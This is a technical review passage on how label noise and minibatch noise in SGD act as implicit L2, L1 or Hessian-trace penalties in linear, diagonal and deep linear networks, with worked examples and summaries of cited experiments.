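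Two steps of weight decay with λ = 0.0125 would remove the same 0.0025. The penalty therefore appears in the mean weight with shuffling but not with fresh draws. With fresh draws it still appears in a typical run, where the weight grows by a factor of 1.2075 every two steps, as a geometric mean. The modified loss correctly predicts this growth and, to first order, the average output after settling, but not the mean weight.

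Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, apply the modified loss to fresh draws as a prediction to test and do not prove convergence. One experiment uses a model (1 + a)(1 + b)x that must reproduce its input x from noisy targets. With a step size of 0.01 and one new example per step, four runs quickly reached the curve where (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1. They then drifted along it until both factors were 1 or both were −1, as predicted. (Their loss has no factor of ½, so the penalty near the curve corresponds to λ = 0.01.)

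This penalty applies to the factors 1 + a and 1 + b, since these determine the size of the gradients, whereas ordinary weight decay would apply to a and b. The solution where both factors equal −1 has a = b = −2, so training with label noise can settle at weights that weight decay would pull towards zero.

### The Hessian-trace penalty

The second theory starts from weights that already fit the data. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, show that label noise then favours solutions where the squared gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples, is small. For a squared loss with the factor ½, this average equals the Hessian trace at any solution that fits every example. The penalty is

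(ησ²/4B) tr(H).

In the two-weight model, tr(H) = u² + v², so for B = 1 the penalty is again a ridge penalty with λ = ησ²/2. In linear regression, the output's gradient is the input, which does not depend on the weights, so the penalty is constant. This agrees with the result that fresh zero-mean noise leaves the mean path unchanged.

Blanc and colleagues derive the penalty from the fluctuations that label noise causes. Directions with steeper curvature receive more noise but also pull the weights back more strongly. The two effects cancel for small steps, so every direction that affects the fit has the same variance. The weights then drift, along the directions that do not affect the fit, towards smaller values of the penalty. (Their informal summary multiplies the penalty by the standard deviation of the noise, but the calculation requires the variance. The theorem itself sets both to 1.)

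Their theorem assumes bounded noise and a sufficiently small step size, and it covers η^(−1.6) steps of training from a point very close to a solution. If the penalty can decrease, the weights move by at least a constant times η^0.4 in that time. This agrees with the two-weight model, where the imbalance changes by a fraction η²σ² per step, and therefore by about η^0.4σ² over the same number of steps. For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the imbalance changes by about 16% in 1,600 steps. The weights take longer to reach balance than the theorem covers.

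*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* extends the result to longer training and larger steps. The proof divides training into short stretches, during which the weights stay close to a path of gradient descent on the penalised loss, with zero-mean fluctuations around it. The penalised loss falls from one stretch to the next until the path comes near a stationary point. The proof assumes that the model outputs are smooth, that training starts near a solution with low loss, that the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and that the gradient does not become too small, relative to the loss, near a solution.

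For larger steps, the paper replaces the Hessian trace with a penalty that weights steep directions more heavily. An eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2),

which is about h/4 when η is small. Its slope is ¼ divided by 1 − ηh/2. At the balanced solution, the only non-zero eigenvalue is h = 2y, and the slope is larger than ¼ by the factor 1/(1 − ηy). This is the finite-step factor found above from the variance of the residual.

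The theorem gives the weights only to within an error of order (ησ²/B)^½, ignoring logarithms. This is precise enough to show that the weights balance, but they shrink by an amount of order ησ², which is smaller than this error when the noise is weak. The theorem is therefore too imprecise to determine whether the mean weight settles at the value for λ = ησ²/2 or for λ = 3ησ²/4.

The Taylor expansion of the averaged gradient gives different coefficients for the mean weight and for balancing. At the balanced solution, u and v each fluctuate with variance c = ησ²/4. If they fluctuated independently, the penalty would be λ = c. Label noise moves them together, so their covariance adds 2c, which gives λ = 3ησ²/4 for the mean weight. Along the zero-loss curve, the calculation gives ησ²/2, the coefficient that governs balancing. The Hessian trace is therefore correct for movement between solutions,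 but calculating the mean's displacement away from them requires the full covariance.

Li, Wang and Arora developed a framework for the same bias. According to Chen and colleagues, it follows the projection of the training path onto the set of minima. In the two-weight model, this separates the slow balancing of the weights from the fast fluctuations in the fit. If η goes to zero while η²k stays fixed, the product stays at y and the imbalance falls as e^(−σ²η²k). The ridge-regularised flow has the same limit if its λ shrinks as ησ²/2 while its training time grows as 1/η.

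## Label noise in two-layer and quadratic linear networks

In a full two-layer linear network, label noise still acts like an L2 penalty, but usually with a different coefficient for each layer. The two-weight model had the same coefficient, λ = ησ²/2, for both weights because it had one input and one output.

### A separate coefficient for each layer

Let W₁ map p inputs to a hidden layer and W₂ map the hidden layer to k outputs. The inputs have identity covariance, and each output has independent label noise of variance σ². Once the network fits the clean targets, its error on an example is just −ε, where ε is the vector of label noise. The gradients on that example are

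−W₂ᵀε xᵀ for W₁, and −ε(W₁x)ᵀ for W₂.

Each is a column vector times a row vector, so its squared norm is the product of the two squared lengths. Because ε and x are independent, we can average the two lengths separately, which gives pσ²‖W₂‖² for the first gradient and kσ²‖W₁‖² for the second. The modified loss adds η/4 times their sum, and a batch of B examples divides the noise by B. The penalty is therefore

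(ησ²/4B)(k‖W₁‖² + p‖W₂‖²).

The ridge coefficient is λ₁ = kησ²/2B for the first layer and λ₂ = pησ²/2B for the second, so the penalty is plain ridge only when k = p. With p = 100 inputs, k = 10 outputs, η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and B = 10, the coefficients are 0.00125 and 0.0125. Weight noise of variance s² = ησ²/2B would give the same two coefficients, since label noise and weight noise both penalise the Hessian trace.

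As with weight noise, the penalty soft-thresholds the singular values of the product W₂W₁. The threshold here is √(λ₁λ₂) = ησ²√(pk)/2B, or about 0.004 in the example. Plain ridge with this coefficient in both layers would learn the same function but give the layers equal squared norms, whereas with label noise the first layer's squared norm is ten times the second's.

We can check the coefficients against the noisy dynamics. The imbalance is now a matrix, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, which gradient flow leaves unchanged. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, in *SGD vs GD*, derive how it changes under stochastic gradient flow with label noise. In our notation, its rate of change is

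(ησ²/B)(pW₂ᵀW₂ − kW₁W₁ᵀ).

Weight decay with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ gives exactly this equation. If k = p, the right-hand side is −kησ²/B times the imbalance, so the imbalance decays exponentially at the same rate in every run. Otherwise the imbalance settles at a non-zero value that depends on the weights.

If the inputs have unequal variances, the penalty on the first layer again applies to the hidden activations. The effect appears in the experiments of *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where two-layer linear networks trained with SGD ended with equal layer norms only when the input covariance was isotropic, whereas gradient descent with weight decay always equalised the norms. The paper also proves that the balance SGD approaches does not depend on the initialisation. Explicit weight decay adds its λ to both layers'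 coefficients, so it moves the balance towards equal norms.

Label noise differs more from ridge when the training set has fewer examples than input dimensions. As in linear regression, the first-layer weights never receive a gradient along input directions that the training data do not span, so label noise cannot shrink them in those directions as a ridge penalty would.

### An L1 penalty on the coefficients

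In the quadratic model, where βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², an L2 penalty on the weights again becomes an L1 penalty on the coefficients. For a given βⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |βⱼ|. The penalty (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) therefore becomes (λ/2)Σ|βⱼ|.

To find λ for label noise, note that the prediction changes with uⱼ at rate 2uⱼxⱼ. Squaring this and averaging as before gives each feature its own ridge coefficient, λⱼ = 2ησ²hⱼ/B, where hⱼ is the mean square of feature j. The penalty on β is then

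(ησ²/B) Σ hⱼ|βⱼ|.

The weights hⱼ can change which features the model selects. Suppose the only training example has feature values 1 and 2 and target 1. The ordinary lasso uses the larger feature, because a coefficient of 0.5 is enough to fit the target. With label noise, the penalty is proportional to 4 × 0.5 = 2 for that solution and 1 × 1 = 1 for a coefficient of 1 on the smaller feature, so the noise favours the smaller feature. Scaling the features to equal mean square removes this difference.

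Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analyse the simpler model βⱼ = θⱼ², which allows only non-negative coefficients. They use full batches with fresh noise on all n labels, so B = n. By Itô's rule, log βⱼ changes at a rate of −4 times the derivative of the L1-penalised loss with respect to βⱼ, plus zero-mean noise. The penalty comes from the same correction that produced ησ²/2 in the two-weight model.

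They assume that some sparse, non-negative β fits the data exactly and that the irrelevant features are not too strongly correlated with the relevant ones. For nearly uncorrelated features with mean square 1, the outcome depends on how the coefficient ησ²/n compares with the true coefficients:

- Below the smallest non-zero one, every irrelevant coefficient tends to zero exponentially. The relevant ones fluctuate around the lasso solution.
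- Above the largest, all coefficients tend to zero and the model learns nothing.
- In between, their theorems do not determine the result.

This holds from any starting point with all βⱼ positive. Without label noise, gradient descent on this model finds a sparse solution only if it starts very close to zero, and training from there is slow.

In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 features and four non-zero coefficients, gradient descent and SGD both recovered the true coefficients to within about 0.0016 with label noise of variance 0.001, but neither recovered them without it. The experiment's step size of 0.1 is 0.05 in our convention, so the L1 coefficient was only 0.00000125, more than a thousand times smaller than the remaining error. A penalty this weak barely shrinks the relevant coefficients, but in theory it also takes about four million steps to reduce an irrelevant coefficient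 by a factor of e.

In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) study the same model with much stronger noise. They prove that SGD with label noise can recover a sparse solution from an arbitrarily large starting point when the step size falls over three stages. The strength of the penalty depends on ησ². Ignoring logarithms, this is of order σ in the first stage, 1 in the second and the square of the target accuracy in the third. The first stage shrinks every weight to at most 1/d, where d is the number of features. In the second, the relevant weights grow back while the others keep shrinking, and in the third, the relevant weights converge to their true values.

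The theorem requires the noise to have a standard deviation of at least about d² times the square of the starting weights, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and starting weights of 1, that is about 10,000, although the true coefficients are only 0 or 1. The number of examples must also grow as the square of the number of relevant features, whereas for the lasso it only has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant features. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' result requires neither such large noise nor a step-size schedule, but it applies to the continuous equation and not to SGD.

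Langevin noise, which increased the squared norm in the model with two weights, cannot replace label noise here either. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when the true coefficients are all zero and there are at most a third as many examples as features, the Langevin diffusion has no stationary distribution, because the set of solutions that fit the data is unbounded.

### How the noise removes redundant directions

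Ridge on the layers of a linear network favours products of low rank. Label noise also reduces the rank of the layers taken together, which we can see with one input, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units have incoming weights u₁ and u₂ and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, and the output is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Multiplying out one step of SGD with noisy residual r gives

u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ → (1 − η²r²)(u₁v₂ − u₂v₁).

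This quantity is a determinant. It is zero when (u₂, v₂) is a multiple of (u₁, v₁), in which case a single hidden unit could replace both. The determinant shrinks by the factor 1 − η²r², as does the imbalance in the model with two weights.

Varre and colleagues prove the general result. Put W₁ and W₂ᵀ side by side to form a matrix Θ with one row per hidden unit and p + k columns. Gradient flow preserves det(ΘᵀΘ). With label noise and identity input covariance, stochastic gradient flow instead gives

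det(ΘᵀΘ) at time t = det(ΘᵀΘ) at time 0 × e^(−2kpησ²t/B).

For other inputs, their total variance replaces p. The weights follow a random path, but the determinant follows this curve in every run. This is because each step multiplies Θ by I + A, where A has non-zero entries only in the blocks that link the inputs to the outputs. The first-order change in the determinant is proportional to the trace of A, which is zero. The second-order change is proportional to −tr(A²), which is never positive, so noise of either sign reduces the determinant.

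Weight decay with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ on the two layers gives the same rate. It shrinks p columns of Θ at rate λ₁ and k columns at rate λ₂, so the determinant falls at rate 2(pλ₁ + kλ₂) = 2kpησ²/B.

The fall in the determinant can exaggerate how much the network has simplified. In the example with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the determinant halves about every 139 steps. But the determinant is the product of 110 eigenvalues, and if they all shrank at the same rate, each would take about 15,000 steps to halve. As Varre and colleagues point out, a vanishing determinant shows only that at least one singular value approaches zero. If the network has fewer than p + k hidden units, the determinant is zero from the start and we learn little from the theorem.

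They therefore also study the individual eigenvalues, for one output and inputs with identity covariance. Let sᵢ be the squared singular values of W₁, and let cᵢ be the component of the second-layer weights along the corresponding hidden direction. Apart from the pull of the loss, the average rate of change of sᵢ is ησ²/B times

pcᵢ² + Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢcⱼ² + sⱼcᵢ²)/(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Each term in the sum is positive if sᵢ is the larger of the two eigenvalues and negative if it is the smaller, so the noise pushes eigenvalues apart. For example, a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 1. Changing both off-diagonal entries to 0.1, or both to −0.1, moves the eigenvalues to about 2.01 and 0.99. Since the sign of the perturbation doesn't matter, these shifts do not cancel on average.

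When there are as many hidden units as inputs, the noise makes log s fall on average, where s is the smallest eigenvalue. Let c be the component that goes with s. In units of c²/s, the first term raises log s at rate p, the repulsion lowers it at a rate above p − 1, and Itô's correction for the logarithm lowers it at a rate of 2, so the net rate is below −1. Varre and colleagues do not solve the full equations, and their analysis holds only until two eigenvalues meet, which they have not ruled out.

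### Leaving the lazy regime

In a very wide network with large enough initial weights, training can fit the data while each weight barely moves. The network then behaves like a linear model built from its random initial features. This is called the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to learn new features. Label noise can move a network from the lazy regime to the rich regime by gradually shrinking its first-layer weights.

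Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, analyse this for a linear network with one output and m hidden units. Each hidden unit starts with an incoming weight vector w of length about 1 and an outgoing weight a of about 1/√m. Once the network fits the data, label noise changes ‖w‖² − a² by an average of

−η²σ²(‖w‖² − pa²)

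per step. This is the layer-weighted penalty with k = 1, applied to a single hidden unit. In a network much wider than its input dimension, pa² is small at the start, so w shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ²/2 per step.

Zhang and colleagues say that a network has left the lazy regime when every w has moved by more than 1/√m. From the shrinkage alone, we would expect this after about 2/(η²σ²√m) steps. They prove that with high probability it has happened by step

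384√(log m)/(η²σ²√m),

which depends on the step size and noise in the same way but has a much larger constant. For m = 10,000, η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the simple estimate is 200 steps and the theorem gives about 117,000. Moving by 1/√m is a change of only 1% in this case, so a network can leave the lazy regime by this definition long before its weights have shrunk substantially.

The proof's conditions are far from practical. The step size must be at most C⁻⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C, and even C = 2 would require a step size below about 10⁻²⁹. The width must be at least of order 1/√η, and the norm of the true linear map can be at most m^(−1/4), so the signal is weak. There is some reason to believe the escape-time formula outside these conditions, because the short calculation above gives the same scaling without them.

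In the second phase, the hidden units align with the true linear map and then grow until the network fits it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for plain gradient descent starting from weights no larger than √η, but they do not prove that label noise shrinks the weights that far. They analyse a simplified process that replaces the second layer's updates with random jumps, and show only that the average squared length of w falls to √η, whereas the second-phase proof requires it to be at most η. Their simulations of the full algorithm show both phases in sequence.

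They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum. At each step they swapped a label for a random wrong one with probability 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The noise improved test accuracy by about 1.5%, and the networks kept more of their accuracy after pruning. In a separate experiment with wide residual networks on 64 images, label noise reduced the norm of the first layer and moved the loss curve away from that of a linearised model.

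The ResNet-18 result is weak evidence for a penalty from noise, because flipping labels also changes the average target. With a flip probability of 0.1 and ten classes, the average target is 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the others. Training on these averages with the usual cross-entropy loss is label smoothing, which regularises the network even without random targets. A run with fixed, smoothed targets would separate the two effects, and a run with weight decay would show whether an L2 penalty could produce the same improvement.

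### The parametrisation decides which norm is penalised

When a network with two scalar weights was trained on noisy targets to reproduce its input, label noise penalised 1 + a and 1 + b rather than the trainable weights a and b. Arditi and colleagues also study this task with weight matrices, where the network computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x. Setting both matrices to zero solves the task exactly. If all outputs are equally noisy, the penalty on the squared norms of I + W₁ and I + W₂ is smallest among exact solutions whenever I + W₁ is a rotation or reflection and I + W₂ reverses it. Infinitely many solutions meet this condition, including zero weights.

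In 16 runs with 16 inputs, I + W₁ ended close to a rotation or reflection but usually not close to the identity. Adding weight decay with λ = 0.01 brought I + W₁ close to the identity.

When the outputs have different noise variances, the noise also determines the singular values. Let output i have variance qᵢ, with an average of 1 over the d outputs. If the first layer multiplies that direction by a, the second must multiply it by 1/a to preserve the input, and the penalty becomes

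(ηd/4B)(a² + qᵢ/a²).

It is smallest at a = qᵢ^(1/4), the fourth root of the noise variance. An output with noise variance 16 therefore has a factor of 2 in the first layer and ½ in the second. A smaller second-layer factor passes less of that output's noise to the first layer.

Explicit weight decay pulls a towards 1, because it penalises (a − 1)² and (1/a − 1)². For an output with variance 4, the factor is 1.41 without weight decay. It falls to 1.31 if λ equals the average coefficient from the noise, ηd/2B, and to 1.11 if λ is ten times as large. The factor never reaches 1, however large λ is. The singular values in the experiments closely matched these predictions.

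If one output has very little noise, the penalty can make the weights larger. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the predicted factors are 0.1 and 10, whose squares sum to about 100, compared with 2 when both factors are 1. In simulations with two outputs, the singular values settled near such predictions. When one output has no noise, the theory has no finite solution, and in simulation the second layer kept growing.

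With identity input covariance, the predictions held across nine combinations of step size and batch size. The average relative error in (I + W₁)ᵀ(I + W₁) was between 0.5% and 4.8%, whereas assuming zero weights would have given 58.5%. The theory was less accurate when the inputs were correlated along directions that did not align with the noise. Reducing the step size did not remove this error, and Arditi and colleagues leave it unexplained. The Hessian-trace results do not explain it either, because they were derived for equally noisy labels.

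With three or more layers, the penalty contains products of squared weights, as it did for weight noise. In the identity task, the theory predicts that only the first and last layers reflect the differences in noise between outputs, while each middle layer is a rotation or reflection times a constant. Experiments with three to five layers matched this prediction.

The result changes if we write each weight matrix as a product, W₁ = A₁B₁ and W₂ = A₂B₂. The network can still represent the same functions, but the gradient for A₁ now contains B₁ and the gradient for B₁ contains A₁. If all four factors are zero, the noise has no effect on any of them, which makes zero weights the only solution with the smallest penalty. For small factors and equal noise, the penalty is plain ridge on the factors with λ = dησ²/2B, or 0.005 in the experiments. This penalty therefore acts on the singular values of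 W₁ and W₂ instead of those of I + W₁ and I + W₂.

Arditi and colleagues compared the two versions, starting them from matching weight matrices. They also added ReLU, a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero. The table gives the total size of what the two layers add to their inputs, relative to the size of x, after 800,000 steps.

| Layers | Noise in the outputs | Direct weights | Factored weights |
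|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal | 0.915 | 0.0016 |
| Linear | Unequal | 1.203 | 0.0016 |
| With ReLU | Equal | 0.868 | 0.0028 |
| With ReLU | Unequal | 0.805 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned the identity to within 1%. With direct weights, the two layers made large changes that cancelled out, while with factored weights they made almost no changes.

In other non-linear networks, label noise can favour the opposite of what ridge favours. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, 2024) study two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. For certain activation functions and linearly independent training inputs, they prove that training with label noise and a small enough step size makes all hidden units respond identically to each training example.

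Suppose a network has eight hidden units that each output the cube of their weight, and the outputs must sum to 8. One unit with weight 2 can fit this target alone, with a squared norm of 4, and ridge regularisation favours this solution. Eight units with weight 1 also fit it, with a squared norm of 8. The Hessian trace is nine times the sum of the fourth powers of the weights, which is 144 for the single unit and 72 for the eight. Label noise favours the smaller trace, and therefore the eight-unit solution, even though its squared norm is twice as large.

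## Minibatch noise that fades as the data are fitted

Label noise shrinks the weights for as long as training lasts, because the targets keep changing. When the targets are clean and the model can fit them all, minibatch noise fades as the errors shrink, because each example's gradient is proportional to its prediction error. Any penalty this noise produces must fade too, and only the total penalty over the run can affect the solution.

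### A coefficient proportional to the loss

Take a diagonal linear network with βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ and train it on one random example at a time. If r is the prediction error on that example and xⱼ its j-th feature, the update is

uⱼ → uⱼ − ηrxⱼvⱼ,  vⱼ → vⱼ − ηrxⱼuⱼ.

As in the two-weight model, each step multiplies the imbalance uⱼ² − vⱼ² by 1 − η²r²xⱼ². The average of r² is twice the loss L. If the size of the error is unrelated to the size of the feature, r²xⱼ² averages 2hⱼL, where hⱼ is the mean square of feature j. Weight decay multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ, so the matching coefficient is

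λⱼ(t) = ηhⱼL(t),

or ηhⱼL(t)/B for batches of B examples. Under constant label noise the loss on the noisy targets levels off near σ²/2, and for hⱼ = 1 this formula returns the earlier λ = ησ²/2.

At time t the imbalance equals its initial value multiplied by exp(−2∫λⱼ dt). If λ is constant, the integral grows without limit and the imbalance decays to zero. With clean targets, the loss can fall quickly enough for the integral to stay finite. The run then ends with an exact fit, no remaining penalty and an imbalance that is smaller than at the start but not zero.

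Gradient flow preserves the imbalance, so a gradient-flow run that ends with the smaller imbalance must have started with it. Fading noise therefore acts more like a smaller initialisation than a constant L2 penalty.

### What gradient flow minimises

The starting point matters because it decides which of the many exact fits gradient flow finds. Start every pair at uⱼ = √2α and vⱼ = 0, so that β = 0 and the imbalance is 2α². Gradient flow multiplies uⱼ + vⱼ by e^(−Gⱼ) and uⱼ − vⱼ by e^(Gⱼ), where Gⱼ is the integral over time of the loss's derivative with respect to βⱼ. Hence

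βⱼ = −α² sinh(2Gⱼ).

The vector G is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and only one exact fit has this form. Woodworth and colleagues showed that it is the exact fit with the smallest value of

ψ(β) = ½ Σⱼ [βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) − (βⱼ² + α⁴)^½ + α²],

a function called the hyperbolic entropy. When α² is much larger than the coefficients, each term is proportional to βⱼ², so gradient flow finds nearly the smallest L2 norm. This is the lazy regime. When α² is very small, each term is close to |βⱼ| ln(1/α), and the solution has nearly the smallest L1 norm.

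Suppose again that the only training example has feature values 1 and 2 and target 1. The L2 solution is (0.2, 0.4) and the L1 solution is (0, 0.5).

| Starting scale α | Coefficients found by gradient flow |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.197, 0.401) |
| 0.1 | (0.048, 0.476) |
| 0.01 | (0.005, 0.4975) |

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove that for small α the distance to the L1 solution in general falls as α^(2(1−ϱ)), where ϱ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. (Their α is the square of ours, up to a constant.) In this example ϱ = ½, so the distance is proportional to α. In their experiments with noisy data ϱ was very close to 1, so even a much smaller α barely changes the solution.

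### The effective initialisation

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse the same model under stochastic gradient flow. They prove that, with high probability and for a small enough constant step size, the flow converges to an exact fit. This fit again minimises the hyperbolic entropy, but with each α replaced by a smaller effective value:

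α∞,ⱼ = α exp(−(ηhⱼ/B) ∫₀^∞ L(t) dt).

The exponent is the integral of the fading coefficient λⱼ. A ridge-regularised flow with those same fading coefficients would therefore end at the same solution. But nobody could choose them in advance, because they depend on the loss along the noisy run. (Pesme and colleagues write β as a difference of squares and use half our loss. Their step size equals ours, and their α is ours divided by √2.)

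To see how large the effect can be, suppose that five true coefficients equal 1, every feature has mean square 1, η = 0.1 and B = 1. For gradient flow, the loss integral is exactly half the hyperbolic entropy of the solution. We can use this value as an estimate for the noisy run if we assume that the run ends near the true coefficients.

| Starting scale α | Loss integral | Effective scale α∞ | Ratio α∞/α |
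|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 11.1 | 0.0033 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 16.9 | 0.00018 | 0.18 |

A smaller start delays the fall in the loss, which gives the noise more time to act. The reduction from 0.1 to 0.058 brings the solution about 42% closer to the L1 solution if ϱ = ½, but only about 5% closer if ϱ = 0.95.

In the opposite limit of large α, the loss integral of gradient flow tends to zero. Pesme and colleagues observed the same for the noisy flow but did not prove it. In that regime SGD and gradient descent reach the same solution.

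### Slower convergence, sparser solution

In this formula, a loss that stays high for longer has a larger integral, which makes the effective start smaller and the solution sparser. Pesme and colleagues compared two SGD runs that differed only in their random draws, and the run with the larger loss integral reached the lower validation loss.

Slowing training with a smaller step size does not help, though, because the loss as a function of training time t hardly changes while the factor η in front of the integral falls. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps and halves the exponent. Pesme and colleagues therefore recommend the largest step size at which training still converges.

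Their main experiment had 40 examples, 100 Gaussian features and five non-zero coefficients. SGD found solutions with lower validation loss than gradient descent at every starting scale they plotted. To test the effective start directly, they computed α∞ from the recorded losses of an SGD run that started at a scale of 0.01 (in their convention), then ran noise-free gradient descent from α∞. Gradient descent converged to almost the same solution as SGD. The validation losses of the two runs were also similar throughout training, which the theorem does not predict.

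This is good evidence for the formula, but the guaranteed effect is tiny. The theorem requires very small steps, and even at the largest step size it allows, the reduction in α guaranteed with 99% confidence is at most about 0.01%. Pesme and colleagues think their bounds are loose. They can prove that the ratio α∞/α falls as a power of α if the coefficients stay within a bound that does not depend on α during training, which is what they observed. The table shows the same pattern, with the ratio multiplied by about 0.56 for each tenfold reduction in α.

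Adding label noise temporarily also enlarges the integral, which shrinks the effective start further without leaving a permanent penalty. Pesme and colleagues added label noise for the first 1,000 steps and then switched it off. The training loss fell much more slowly than with ordinary SGD, but after a million steps the solution was far better, although it had not yet converged. Minibatch noise and label noise move the weights only along directions set by the training inputs, and the result would fail for noise of equal strength in every direction.

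### Large steps

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, derive an exact version of the formula for SGD itself and for full-batch gradient descent, with any sequence of step sizes, provided that training converges to an exact fit. The effective start satisfies

α∞,ⱼ² = α² ∏ₖ |1 − η²gⱼ(k)²|,

where gⱼ(k) is the j-th component of the batch gradient with respect to β at step k. This is the multiplication rule for the imbalance, applied once per step. The exact result also includes a small shift in the starting point of β, which under reasonable step sizes is at most α² per coefficient.

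The formula also applies to full batches, so large steps shrink the effective start even without noise. But in an experiment by Even and colleagues with 20 examples, 30 features and three non-zero coefficients, larger steps improved the solutions of SGD and worsened those of gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges.

This happens because α shrinks by different amounts for different features. For small α the hyperbolic entropy is close to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ln(1/αⱼ), so a feature whose α has shrunk more is penalised more heavily. Suppose the three true coefficients equal 1. At the first step from β = 0, the squared full-batch gradient averages 1.2 for a relevant feature and 0.15 for an irrelevant one, so gradient descent shrinks α eight times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, for the relevant features. With single-example gradients the averages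 are 5 and 3, so the shrinkage is much more even and the penalty stays closer to an ordinary L1 norm.

Noise is thus useful here partly because it spreads the effect of large steps over all the weights. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) similarly notes, citing earlier experiments on sparse feature learning, that large steps may not be enough without stochasticity.

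### Rank-one networks forget their start differently

Fading noise does not always favour sparse solutions. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, study deep linear networks with one output in which every weight matrix except the last is a column vector times a row vector. Such a network behaves like an ordinary deep linear network with a special initialisation. Diagonal networks lack this link, because gradient descent on an ordinary network does not keep the weight matrices diagonal.

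From a very small balanced start, gradient flow on a rank-one network finds the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, not the smallest L1 norm. A larger start adds a pull towards the initial direction of the weights. Lyu and Zhu show that minibatch noise adds another term, proportional to η/B and to an integral that contains the loss. In most cases this term partly cancels the pull of the starting point, which moves the solution towards the smallest L2 norm. In a single-layer network the extra term is zero, which agrees with the results for least squares.

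They cannot solve the integral, so their argument for cancellation is qualitative. In one run, the cosine of the angle between the accumulated noise term and the initial direction was 0.93, where 1 is perfect alignment. They also trained three-layer rank-one networks and ordinary four-layer linear networks on 40 examples with 100 features. At every starting scale tested, SGD with batches of four ended closer to the smallest-L2 solution than gradient descent did.

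A fading ridge penalty on the weights accounts for both outcomes. In a diagonal network, as before, it acts as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. In a rank-one network, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given output vector θ depends only on ‖θ‖ and grows with it, so the penalty favours a small L2 norm instead. In both cases the noise weakens the influence of the starting point.

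### Deep linear networks, one mode at a time

Corlouer and colleagues study how minibatch noise affects a deep linear network as it learns. The target is a matrix M, the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, and every batch contains new data. They split the network's product matrix along the singular directions of M. Each direction, or mode, has a target singular value s and a current amplitude a, which starts near zero.

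For N layers that are balanced and aligned with M, gradient flow gives

da/dt = N a^(2−2/N) (s − a).

With two layers this is logistic growth at rate 2s, so modes with large singular values appear first. In between, the loss sits on plateaus near saddle points. SGD adds random kicks whose variance per unit time is

(η/B) N² a^(4−4/N) [2(s − a)² + σ²],

where σ² is the variance of any label noise. (It also adds a drift of order η/B, which we leave out.) Without label noise the kicks are weak at the start, when small weights make the gradients small, and weak again at the end, when the error is small. For two layers they are strongest at a = s/2 and for four layers at a = 0.6s, so the peak always comes before the network has fully learned the mode.

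Strong label noise eliminates this peak. With two layers, the peak exists only if σ² is at most s²/4. For σ² = 0.1, modes with singular values of 1 and 0.7 would have a peak, but a mode with singular value 0.4 would not.

With clean labels, the minibatch noise vanishes at a = s, so SGD ends at the same point as gradient flow. If the labels are noisy, the amplitude keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about (ηN/2B)σ²s^(2−2/N). In a two-layer network with η = 0.005, B = 1, σ² = 0.1 and s = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.022.

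Corlouer and colleagues place the centre of this distribution at the point where the average push on the amplitude is zero, slightly above s. However, the noise grows with the amplitude, and the exact solution of the two-layer, two-weight model has a mean below s, by ησ²/2B = 0.00025. For a full network with 12 inputs and 12 outputs, the layer penalties derived earlier give a larger shift of 0.003, because they also include noise that passes between modes. Either shift would be hard to see in a distribution this wide.

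### When the layers are not balanced or aligned

Corlouer and colleagues mostly used 12 × 12 weight matrices, a target with singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and small random starting weights that were neither balanced nor aligned. The measured noise along each mode still peaked before the network had learned that mode. The peak's height was roughly proportional to η and to 1/B, as the formula predicts.

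Alignment held fairly well. Most of the amplitudes that mix two modes stayed small, though a few rose briefly while the network was learning a mode. Balance held less well. The imbalance shrank relative to the weights, mainly because the weights grew. Its absolute size changed little, and the networks never came as close to balance as those that had started balanced. A fading coefficient would produce this pattern if its integral were too small to balance the layers before the noise faded.

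SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, from largest singular value to smallest, but took longer. The theory explains little of this delay. In the two-layer equation with η = 0.005, B = 1 and s = 1, noise slows the early growth of a typical run by only about 0.5%. In one experiment, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the stochastic differential equation meant to model it took 30.

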